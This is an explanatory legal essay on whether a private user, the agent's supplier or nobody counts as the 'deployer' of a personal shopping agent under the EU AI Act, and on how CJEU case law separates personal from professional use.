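# Who counts as the deployer when a personal AI agent does business

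## What is a personal AI agent, and why does it matter who deploys it?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, booking or negotiating, for a private individual. The user states an aim in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out on websites, in apps, and in messages to people or other software. Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok can each complete an order for a shopper, from finding the product to paying for it, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). For that report, Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counted agents' purchases around Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

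AI laws often put duties on the "deployer" of a system, roughly whoever puts it to use. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines the deployer as whoever uses an AI system under their authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. A person who uses an agent to furnish a flat seems clearly covered by this personal-use exemption. But the agent may deal with businesses all day, and those businesses may care a lot about who should be supervising it. This raises the questions of whether anyone holds the deployer's duties if the user does not, and who bears the loss when the agent gets something wrong.

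### From instruction to payment

A chatbot asked for a dishwasher under 600 euros returns a list, perhaps with current prices, whereas an agent also buys the dishwasher. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, makes a similar distinction. Under its definitions, looking up live information does not make a system an agent. An agent uses the information to plan and act repeatedly, often by operating other software, until it has finished a task of several steps. To do this, it needs some ability to plan, access to tools such as a browser, and a memory of what it has already done.

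For example, Maya lives in an EU country and needs a dishwasher for her own flat. She tells her personal agent to buy one for at most 600 euros, and she has set it to pay without asking her first.

The agent first turns her sentence into a task. It needs her address and the width of the gap under her counter. It may have some of this from earlier conversations, and it should ask for the rest. Agents often fail at this stage. Visa, the card network, had 22 personal agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or didn't ask the question that mattered, such as whether a television would work for gaming.

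Next the agent opens shops' websites and compares prices, including delivery. It finds a good dishwasher for 640 euros at a shop that has its own sales agent. The two agents exchange messages, and the shop's agent lowers the price to 590 euros with delivery. Maya's agent accepts the shop's terms, fills in the order form and pays. It may use a card number she has stored or present a payment mandate, a signed digital record of what a user allowed an agent to buy and within what limits. Then it tells Maya that a dishwasher is coming on Thursday. The last few steps can take seconds, and the DRCF points out that a user may struggle to follow an agent that compares, accepts terms and pays almost at once.

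The shop is Maya's counterparty, the party on the other side of the deal. Under consumer law, Maya is a consumer, an individual acting outside her trade, business or profession, and the shop is a trader, acting for the purposes of its own. The shop's sales agent is a business-run agent, an AI system that a business uses to deal with customers or other businesses. It may run on the same model as Maya's agent, but it works for the shop. Walmart reported that users of Sparky, its shopping assistant, spent 35% more per order than its average customer. Wahba lists this figure among the technology's promising signs for retailers, but a shopper would have reason to worry if her own agent produced the same result. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people who spend more may be more likely to use it.

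The business-run agent is also the easy case for AI law. The shop uses the agent under its own authority and for its own trade, so the shop is the deployer. It is much less obvious who the deployer is on Maya's side of the conversation.

### Who is in the chain

Five parties have a hand in the purchase, and no one of them has the whole of it in view.

| Party | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the underlying model behaves in general, through training | Whatever the supplier sends to the model |
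| Supplier, which offers the agent to the public | The agent's tools, default settings, approval steps and terms of use | Maya's instructions and, in most designs, the agent's steps |
| User (Maya) | The task, the price limit, the permissions | What the agent shows her, which may include a log |
| Shop or platform | Prices, terms of sale, its own sales agent, access to its site | The visit, the messages and the order, though perhaps not that software placed it |
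| Payment firm | Whether the payment goes through | The amount, the shop and the account, but usually not the conversation behind them |

One company can fill more than one row. Meta develops the model, Muse Spark, and also supplies the agent, Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud, which also stores the user's data and passwords. A second agent on that machine, the Sentinel, checks what Muse is about to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when necessary. Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. At checkout, Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, generates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the real one.

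The user can watch the agent's browser, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes, and can read a record of what Muse has done and plans to do, but Meta provides both. Meta also plans a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can access the data in the ordinary version. Meta has a financial stake in the agents' purchases too, because it hopes to use transaction fees on them to cover the cost of running Muse, which most people use free, writes Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*.

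Shops see much less. In the last week of November 2026, 20% of the agent-placed orders that Forter recorded went through a commerce protocol, which lets software identify itself and place an order in a standard form. The other 80% presumably went through pages designed for people, where a shop may have trouble telling Maya's agent from Maya.

### How much the agent does alone

Suppliers use the word "agent" for software that does very different amounts on its own. The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy:

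1. A **tool** does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document.
2. An **assistant** plans a few steps, searches and proposes the next move, but leaves it to the user to carry the move out.
3. An **operator** handles a limited job from start to finish once the user has authorised it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back.
4. A **collaborator** starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, within set bounds, and needs human approval for high-impact decisions.
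5. An **autonomous actor** makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps subject to a budget limit or an off switch.

Maya's agent is an operator. She authorised one job, with a ceiling on the price, and it did the rest.

When the DRCF published the scale in March 2026, it placed most practical systems at the assistant and operator levels and called the collaborator level mostly theoretical. That judgement was soon out of date. Meta released Muse in the United States in September, and says the agent makes suggestions unprompted, draws up a plan for a long-term goal, advances it "on its own" and checks with the user before sensitive actions. This is close to the DRCF's wording for a collaborator, though a launch announcement is weak evidence of how well the product does these things.

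At the checkout, the same product acts more like an assistant. In the UK, users must approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November, instead lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets. So the level describes a task and its settings more than a product. A user may turn an assistant into an operator by changing one setting, and may not think of that as a decision with any legal weight. Maya approved a kind of purchase and a maximum price. If her agent had stopped at 590 euros and asked, she would have approved a particular machine from a particular shop.

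### How many people let agents buy

Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2026. It was already available in the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia (Hutchinson, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*, 2026). Fourteen British retail and travel companies joined the launch as partners, including Marks & Spencer, Currys, Argos and easyJet (Business Quarter, *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain*, 2026). Users can connect their existing accounts with some partners so that Muse can reorder their usual groceries, while for other partners Muse navigates the website.

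Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November, two months after its release (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). It is harder to say how many of them let it pay for anything. Surveys measure willingness, which depends on what people are asked to hand over. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. In January, the research firm Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI make the purchase decision itself. Willingness peaked at 11%, for low-stakes goods such as personal care products and household supplies. Maya hands over both the decision and the payment for a large appliance, which is more than most people were willing to do, at least before Muse came out.

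Payment records also suggest that AI agents still make few purchases. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, Landymore writes, citing the New York Times. Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about two thousand times as much. The average agent-placed order on Forter's network this season was $218. If Stripe's orders were of similar size, $20 million would be about 90,000 purchases, which is very few compared with 11 million users. Agent-placed orders are growing fast, however. Forter counted 197 times as many in the same shopping week as in the 2025 peak season, though that multiple reflects the small number in 2025 as much as the number now. Stripe's head of economic research called it "a three-month-old technology" and said that the people who use it seem to be coming back.

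### What hangs on the word "deployer"

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and models enough to cover them. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. Heavier requirements for agents that count as high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Some of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, who may have to assign someone to supervise the system, tell people about its use, keep its records or answer to a regulator, depending on the system. Nobody has these deployer duties for Maya's agent unless someone counts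 as its deployer.

Outside the Act, people use "deployer" more loosely. The DRCF warns that agentic systems may be "optimised to advance deployers' objectives", perhaps because of undisclosed partnerships. The regulators evidently have a company in mind, since the warning would make little sense if the deployer were Maya, who wants the agent to advance her objectives. So does the law firm Ashurst, whose summary of the paper, *DRCF*, describes accountability as spread across model providers, system providers and "downstream deployers". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces UK consumer law and is one of the DRCF's four members, instead refers to "suppliers" in its statement on Muse, and holds them responsible for telling users about an agent's risks and limits. A company cannot assume that "deployer" in one document and "supplier" in another refer to the same party,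 or to different ones.

Other branches of law don't use the word "deployer". Agency law governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. An agent with authority can bind the principal to a contract, much as a company's buyer can commit the company to an order. The authority is actual if the principal granted it, and apparent if the principal's conduct led others to believe in it. Agency law developed around agents who were people or companies. Software is neither, so calling it an "agent" doesn't establish that it is one in law. But Maya is roughly in the position of a principal, because she gave the instruction and the dishwasher is for her.

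Suppose the purchase goes badly, and the agent pays 640 euros for a machine too wide for the gap. Contract and agency law determine whether Maya has to honour the deal. Payment rules determine whether she authorised a payment above her limit and, if she did not, who refunds it. Consumer law bears on whether she can return the machine and whether the agent's supplier misled her about what the agent could do. AI regulation bears on whether anyone should have been supervising the agent. The answer to one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others. A regulator might fine a deployer without Maya recovering her 640 euros, or she might get a full refund even though her agent had no deployer.

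## Is a private person the deployer of their own agent under the EU AI Act?

A private person is probably not the deployer of their own agent, so long as the activity is private. Maya meets every other part of the definition of a deployer, and only the personal-use exemption excludes her. The Act states that exemption twice, in different words, which makes it harder to apply when someone acts partly for private reasons and partly for work. Even without the exemption, most deployer duties would not apply to an ordinary purchase like Maya's dishwasher order.

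### The definition

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the opening articles of the Act as they have stood since 27 July 2026. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as an individual, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except where the system "is used in the course of a personal non-professional activity".

A private individual can therefore be a deployer. Her agent cannot, because software is neither a person nor a body.

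*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "use". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) clarify some of its limits. People who only receive an AI system's output, such as a shop employee reading a message from Maya's agent, are not deployers. Employees who operate a system on their employer's instructions are not deployers either, because the employer is the deployer. Maya sets the agent a task for her own benefit, so she very likely uses it in the Act's sense.

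Authority is less obvious when the software chooses its own steps. The Commission takes authority to mean "assuming responsibility" for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. A deployer doesn't need technical control, as long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it. The Commission added this point about technical control after its May consultation draft (European Commission, 2026). It seems to rule out the argument that an agent's autonomy leaves its user without authority. Maya didn't pick the shop or decide how to haggle, but she decided to use an agent, gave it a task and a price limit, and let it pay without asking her.

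If "assuming responsibility" means being legally responsible, the definition is circular, because it is supposed to help establish who is legally responsible. One of the Commission's examples suggests that the phrase means actually deciding whether and how to use AI. In that example, a company that commissions an advertisement but doesn't decide whether or how the advertising agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, if Maya hired a human personal shopper who chose to use AI, the shopper would be the deployer. When Maya uses her own agent, she makes that decision herself.

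### "Personal" and "purely personal"

Article 2(10) words the exemption differently. The Act "does not apply to obligations of deployers who are natural persons" (human beings) if they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity".

Under Article 3(4), a private user is not a deployer, yet Article 2(10) exempts deployers who are private users from their duties. If the definition already excludes these people, Article 2(10) has nobody to exempt. The definition also lacks the word "purely", which appears in Article 2(10). The European Commission's *Recital 13*, which explains the term "deployer", repeats the definition without that word. The recital adds that using an AI system may affect people other than the deployer, but does not address what this means for private users.

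For the dishwasher, both provisions lead to the same result. They may lead to different results if Maya also translates documents for money and has her agent buy a desk for both that work and her private letters. One could start from Article 3(4) and ask whether the purchase as a whole is personal. If it is, Maya is not a deployer, and Article 2(10) cannot make her one, because it only removes duties. Alternatively, one could treat the two provisions as a single rule and read "purely" into both. Then any real professional share in the purchase would make Maya a deployer.

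The wording favours starting from the definition, but that makes all of Article 2(10) redundant, and lawyers are reluctant to read a provision as having no effect. EU courts have dealt with mixed personal and professional purposes under other laws, and their tests might be used here.

The European Commission's Guidelines do not settle the matter. They take "purely personal" to mean that a person must act in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. An activity is professional if it brings regular economic benefit, or if the person is otherwise engaged in a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. This test helps classify Maya's translating, but not a desk that serves two purposes. The Commission notes in a footnote that the definition of deployer also excludes private users. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an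 authoritative interpretation.

The European Commission also changed its position on what "personal" adds to "non-professional". In its May draft, it argued that crimes are never purely personal, even when nobody profits, and that neither is a deep fake of a town's mayor that a resident posts online to criticise local policy. (A deep fake is AI-made image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects or events and falsely appears authentic.) The Commission removed both passages from the July version and instead listed deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity among the exempt uses.

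Suppose Maya has her agent fabricate a photograph of a cracked dishwasher door to get a refund from a shop. Under the May draft, the fraud would have taken her outside the exemption, and she would have had to label the picture as fake. The final Guidelines no longer support that conclusion. The change makes little difference to the shop, because a person committing fraud was never likely to attach the label, and the exemption is no defence under other laws.

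The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, could have fixed the mismatch, but it amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 and left these two provisions unchanged.

### The duties that fall away

The Omnibus did change some of the duties, and it postponed those for high-risk systems. The table shows the position after its amendments.

| Provision | Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
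|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; amended July 2026 |
| Article 26 | Follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs, inform certain affected people | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
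| Article 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before use | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, when they deploy high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50(1) | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
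| Article 50(3) | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(4) | Label deep fakes, and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

Maya owes none of the deployer duties, and several would require nothing of her even if she did. Article 4, for example, concerns an organisation's staff and the people who operate AI for it, and Maya has no staff. She also does not use the agent on the supplier's behalf, so Article 4 does not oblige the supplier to teach her how to use it safely. The European Union has also relaxed the article, so that organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

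Articles 26 and 27 apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by what they do. It places personal assistants, which answer email and book travel, under Article 50 and not among the high-risk systems. An agent with the same architecture becomes high-risk when it screens job applicants.

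The exemption would matter much more if Maya used an agent to hire a nanny. A company that uses a high-risk recruitment agent will have to tell applicants about the agent and assign a competent person to oversee it. Hiring someone for one's own household seems likely to count as a personal activity, though this is not certain. If it does, Maya would have neither duty, even though the applicants may have as much at stake as they would with a company.

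A shopping agent could bargain by telephone and analyse the salesperson's voice for signs that the price might drop. Under Article 50(3), a business using the agent would have to tell the salesperson about this analysis, but Maya would not. Article 50(1) would ensure that the salesperson knew the caller was an AI system, but not that it was analysing their voice.

### What the shop's staff must know

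The exemption does not change the provider's duties, whether or not the provider charges for the agent and wherever the provider is based. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design the agent so that people who interact with it learn that it is AI. The European Commission applies this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. The duty protects people who represent a company as well as consumers, so it covers the shop's staff.

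Whether the duty applies can change several times during one purchase. It does not apply while Maya's agent haggles with the shop's sales agent, because no human takes part and the Commission excludes background exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a person. If the shop's agent then hands the chat to an employee, the duty applies, although Maya's agent may not detect the change. To address this, the Commission says an agent should disclose what it is whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. For a shopping agent, that could mean almost every chat, email and telephone call. Filling in an order form does not count as interaction, even if the employee who packs the dishwasher reads what the agent typed, because the Commission requires a two-way exchange.

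The Commission does not accept a notice in the terms and conditions as sufficient disclosure, nor a generic word such as "assistant". An email that begins "I'm Maya's assistant" would fail, because many people have human assistants. The provider must also make sure that the agent says it is AI when someone asks. Disclosure is not required where it is obvious that one is dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A provider could hardly rely on it when its agent writes fluent emails to shops that serve human customers all day.

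The Commission also wants agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This requirement was not in the May draft, and Article 50(1) itself covers only disclosure that the other party is an AI system. A provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty that the legislature did not enact. The shop needs to know who is buying, but it could not learn from Maya's name whether she was buying for her home or for a business, and so whether the agent had a deployer.

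It also would not show the shop how much the agent may spend. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold verifiable credentials showing an agent's identity and what it may do, but this is one possible technique, not a requirement. Whether an agent should disclose more than the law requires is partly a matter of good conduct.

These duties can apply to providers that do not serve EU customers. A provider outside the EU falls under the Act if its system's output is used in the EU, though the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. If a British user's Muse writes to a hotel in Lisbon, for example, Meta would struggle to argue that the message was unforeseeable, because it launched Muse in the UK with travel companies as partners.

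National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the agent and the underlying model. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Fines that the AI Office imposes go to the EU budget, so a shop that lost a sale to a disguised agent would have to seek compensation under another law.

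### Nobody, the supplier or Maya

In the dishwasher purchase, the agent probably has no deployer. Maya is the one using it under her authority, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes her. The Act does not require every AI system to have a deployer. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if the system is free or the customer is a private person. The Act then regulates the system through its provider.

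One reason to call the supplier the deployer is that it controls much that Maya does not. It may run the agent on its own computers, as Meta does with Muse, and it decides which actions need the user's approval. A company can also be both the provider and the deployer of a system. The European Commission gives the example of a company that builds an AI system and uses it to make deep fakes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* makes a broader case for applying the Act to AI companies that use their own systems in-house.

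In these cases, however, the company uses the system for its own purposes. Maya's agent is buying a dishwasher because Maya wants one, and under the Commission's test, who chooses the purpose matters more than who has technical control. If hosting an AI system were enough to make a company its deployer, almost every provider of an online AI service would be a deployer too, and the Act would have little reason to separate the two roles.

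The definition's exception also depends on how the system "is used", not on who uses it. Even if the supplier and Maya were both using the agent, they would be using it for her private purchase, so on a literal reading neither would be a deployer. I doubt that a court would let a large company benefit from this reading, since the company's own activity is plainly commercial and Article 2(10) exempts only human beings. But the definition is still a weak basis for holding the supplier liable.

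The supplier's position changes if it sells a service instead of a tool. A concierge company, for example, might promise to find customers a dishwasher and use its own agent to find it. The company would then resemble the advertising agency in the Commission's example, because it decided for itself whether and how to use AI. A consumer app and a concierge service could run on the same software, so a supplier's status may depend on what it promised to do and whose interests the agent pursues.

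Entering into a commercial transaction does not make Maya a deployer, because only the shop is acting professionally. She is buying a dishwasher for her own kitchen. If buying from a business were enough to make an activity professional, the exemption would cover hardly any agent that spends money.

The Commission's wording supports this argument, probably more than the Commission intended. It treats any activity through which people "gain an economic benefit on a regular basis" as professional. Maya's agent only got 50 euros off the dishwasher, but an agent that renegotiated her telephone and electricity contracts every few months would save her money regularly. Taken literally, the wording might make her a professional. But the same sentence also mentions people "otherwise involved" in a business, trade or occupation, which suggests that the Commission meant earning money rather than saving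 it.

### Why agents strain the two roles

The European Commission has not said who it considers the deployer of a consumer's agent. On its help page about agents, it calls its regulatory thinking "only preliminary". Besides Article 50, it singles out Article 5's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which might require safeguards in an agent's design. These bans have applied since February 2025. They concern practices reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so they would not stop an agent from bargaining hard in the ordinary way.

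Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents when they surveyed the field in April 2026. The July Guidelines have since filled part of that gap, but only for transparency. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to an annex of the Act as an example in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this addition creates no duties for users or suppliers. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on Article 26, which would be a natural place to explain what authority over an agent means.

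Legal scholars appear more worried than the Commission. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that one can tell where a system begins and ends, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among people with clearly separate roles. They think these assumptions are more likely to fail with agents, and that agents widen the existing gaps between what model developers, system providers and deployers know. *Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further, arguing that the line between provider and deployer "collapses" when a deployer in effect builds a new system by taking an openly available model, adding software that lets it act repeatedly, and connecting it to a live database.

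This criticism mostly concerns businesses, where several companies may each arguably be the provider or deployer. Maya's purchase, by contrast, has no deployer. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on deployers to monitor the system in use and report serious problems to the provider. A provider whose customers are all private users cannot count on such reports and must find the problems itself. The supplier of a hosted agent may be able to do this from its own records, though this would reduce its users' privacy somewhat.

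The collapse that *Mind The Gap* describes could affect a private person who builds an agent at home. Suppose Maya downloads an open model and connects it to her email and bank card. Under Article 3(3), a provider can be an individual who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, and under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Article 2(10) would not help her because it covers only deployers' duties, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50. Maya might then have to make sure that her agent tells a shop's staff that it is an AI.

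She could reply that nobody puts a private tool into service "under its own name or trademark", and a regulator is unlikely to pursue her. A similar difficulty could arise if the supplier had ruled out recruitment and Maya used the agent to screen nannies anyway. Nannini and colleagues explain that under Article 25, a deployer or "other third party" who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Maya might then avoid a deployer's duties but take on the heavier duties of a provider.

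## When does personal use become professional use?

The AI Act has no threshold for use that is partly personal and partly professional. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, says the boundary needs to be worked out for freelancers and small business owners, but does not work it out. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for small German companies, treats only purely personal use as exempt and warns that even voluntary work for an association may go beyond that. The guide gives no reason, and the warning is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's test. That test depends on regular economic benefit or involvement in a business, trade or occupation, and an association's unpaid treasurer has neither.

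Older EU law offers several thresholds between personal and professional use. Consumer law gives people who act privately rights against businesses, while data protection law frees them from duties towards others. The AI Act's exemption works like the one in data protection law, because it frees Maya from duties meant to protect other people. But its term "non-professional" is closer to the wording of consumer law. Payment and product liability law have their own personal-purpose limits, which matter once someone has lost money.

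### Buyers and sellers with a business on the side

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set its strictest threshold for who counts as a consumer in *Johann Gruber v Bay Wa AG* (2005). It held that a buyer with a mixed purpose is a consumer under EU jurisdiction rules only if the business part is negligible. Those rules let consumers sue a foreign trader at home in many cases, while other buyers often have to go to the trader's courts. Gruber, an Austrian farmer, lived with his family in one part of a farm building and kept more than 200 pigs in another. He bought roof tiles for the building from a German company, found that their colours varied, and sued in Austria. The living quarters took up slightly more than 60% of the floor area, but the CJEU held that a larger private part was not enough. Gruber had to prove that the business part was negligible.

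Even a buyer who passes this test can lose the protection by looking like a business. The CJEU's examples include using business stationery, having goods delivered to a business address and mentioning the recovery of value added tax (VAT). Courts consider such signals only if evidence of the actual purpose does not settle the matter. The CJEU confirmed this sequence in 2023, according to GAVC Law's *The CJEU on consumer signalling with a view to the protected categories* (2023).

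A personal agent could easily send these signals by accident. Suppose Maya's agent is buying a dishwasher entirely for her personal use. It knows her VAT number from her translating work, sees that the shop offers business customers a lower price, and fills in the number. She might then lose the right to sue the shop in her home courts, although a court would first have to treat the agent's conduct as hers. If the facts remain unclear, national law determines whether she gets the benefit of the doubt, as EAPIL's *CJEU Rules on "Implied Waiver" of Consumer Status under Brussels I bis* (2023) explains.

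Recital 17 of the Consumer Rights Directive, the EU law that lets people cancel most online orders within 14 days, is much more generous. It treats a buyer with a mixed purpose as a consumer if the business part does not predominate. Recent ECL's *CJEU confirms* (2023) describes a 2023 judgment in which the CJEU adopted the same threshold for unfair contract terms. A married couple, one of them self-employed, had used 35% of a bank loan to settle a company's debts and 65% to renovate their house. The CJEU told the national court to consider that split along with other circumstances, such as whether the bank had made the loan conditional on paying off business debts.

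The farm building and the loan were split between private and business use in roughly the same proportions, yet the couple could well be consumers and the farmer almost certainly could not. The results differ because the CJEU interprets "consumer" according to the purpose of each law. The consumer rule on jurisdiction is an exception, and companies need to know in advance where their customers can sue them, so the court reads it narrowly. It reads "consumer" broadly in the law on unfair terms because that law exists to protect the weaker party.

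These were single transactions, whereas a subscription to an agent may last for years. The CJEU's *Schrems v Facebook* (2018) concerned such a long relationship. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had used Facebook privately since 2008. In 2011 he added a page on which he publicised his books, his lectures (some of them paid) and his lawsuits against the company. Facebook objected when he sued it in Vienna as a consumer. The CJEU held that someone whose use of a long-term digital service was predominantly non-professional at the start remains a consumer unless that use has since become predominantly professional. Neither his campaigning nor his expertise deprived Schrems of that status.

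The *Schrems* judgment first repeats the "negligible" test from *Gruber*, then states something much closer to a predominance test without explaining how the two fit together. Recent ECL notes that in 2023 the CJEU maintained that the strict *Gruber* test still governs jurisdiction. For Maya, *Schrems* matters most in a dispute with her agent's supplier. If she starts letting the agent chase her translation clients for payment, she probably remains a consumer towards the supplier until such work becomes the main use. It is unclear how anyone would measure the main use, because counting tasks and counting money spent could easily give opposite answers. For example, the agent might send 200 payment reminders to her clients and buy one dishwasher for her home.

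A private seller who becomes a trader takes on duties towards her buyers. Evelina Kamenova sold a second-hand watch on a Bulgarian platform, and the buyer complained that it did not match the description. The Bulgarian consumer authority then found that she had eight advertisements online at once, and fined her for omitting information that traders must give, such as their address and the buyer's right to withdraw. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *A person who publishes a number of sales advertisements on a website* (2018), she was a trader only if she acted for purposes relating to a trade, business, craft or profession. The national court had to decide that on all the facts.

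*Becoming a 'trader' in the platform economy* (Recent ECL, 2018) lists factors for deciding whether a seller is a trader. They include whether the selling is organised, whether the goods are all of one type, and whether the seller wants a profit, knows more about the goods than her buyers do, is subject to VAT, or bought the goods to resell them. No single factor is decisive. Wanting to make a profit is not enough by itself, and neither is running several advertisements at once.

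### Private people who affect others

EU data protection law does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The CJEU interpreted this household exemption under a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive and kept the exemption.

In the first case, summarised in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), Bodil Lindqvist made web pages on her home computer for parishioners in the Swedish parish where she helped prepare people for Communion. She described 18 of her colleagues in a mildly humorous way, gave some of their telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined about 450 euros. Lindqvist argued that her activity was not commercial, but Mondaq's *The First ECJ Interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive* explains that the argument failed because she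 had made the data available to an indefinite number of people.

The CJEU narrowed the exemption further in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). After repeated attacks on his family's home, Ryneš mounted a camera under the eaves that recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The recording helped to identify two suspects in a later attack, one of whom challenged the camera's legality. The CJEU held that filming even part of a public space is "directed outwards" from the private setting, so the exemption did not apply even though Ryneš's purpose was entirely private.

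The CJEU gave two reasons for reading the exemption narrowly, and both could apply to the AI Act. The exemption removes protection for other people's fundamental rights, and it covers only "purely" personal activity. That word also appears in Article 2(10) of the AI Act, though not in Article 3(4). However, the narrow reading did Ryneš relatively little harm, because data protection law let him rely on his legitimate interest in protecting his family. The AI Act has no comparable general provision that a private deployer could use. The European Commission also seems unwilling to follow *Lindqvist* fully, since it now treats deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity as exempt, even though a public post can reach an indefinite number of people just as a parish website can.

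| Case or rule | What it decides | Private status ends when |
|---|---|---|
| *Gruber* | Where a buyer can sue | The business purpose is more than negligible |
| Recital 17, and the 2023 judgment on unfair terms | Whether a buyer has consumer rights | The business purpose predominates |
| *Schrems* | Where the user of a long-term digital service can sue | The use becomes predominantly professional |
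| *Kamenova* | Whether a seller owes a trader's duties | The facts as a whole show selling for the purposes of a trade |
| *Lindqvist* | Whether data protection law binds a private person | The person publishes others' data to an indefinite number of people |
| *Ryneš* | Whether data protection law binds a private person | The activity is directed outwards, even in part |

### Four versions of the dishwasher

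Maya's original purchase, for her own flat, counts as personal use under every test. The agent's emails may name a shop employee, but the CJEU accepts that private correspondence remains a household activity even if it incidentally concerns other people.

The tests start to diverge if Maya sometimes lets the flat to tourists. In the CJEU's *Zabitoń* (2024), a police officer and a school principal living in London borrowed money to buy one flat in Warsaw and let it. A professional property manager acted as their agent in the loan, the purchase and the tenancy. The CJEU considered the two buyers consumers, subject to the Polish court's checks, even though they sought rental income and used a specialist. By that reasoning, Maya doesn't become a professional merely because a capable agent does the work for her.

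She would therefore probably keep her protection against unfair terms in the dishwasher sale, although tourist lets involve more guests and more work than a single tenancy. She could still be a trader in her dealings with the guests if the letting is organised and regular, since the CJEU has long accepted that one person can be a consumer in one contract and a business in another. The European Commission's test for the AI Act, however, treats activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional. Monthly rent is a regular benefit, so the test, taken literally, would make the Warsaw couple professionals when they used AI to manage the flat, even though they were consumers when they borrowed the money to buy it.

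Next, suppose that Maya's translation studio adjoins her home, and the machine will wash dishes from both, with perhaps 30% of its use for the studio. She is a consumer under Recital 17 but not under *Gruber*, because 30% is hardly negligible. If the shop is in another EU country, she could challenge its unfair terms as a consumer but would lack a consumer's right to sue in her own country. An earlier judgment about a flat in a co-owned building had hinted at an even more generous rule. Recent ECL (2022) read it as suggesting that a person might qualify as a consumer so long as the use was not exclusively professional. The 2023 judgment instead adopted a test of predominant purpose.

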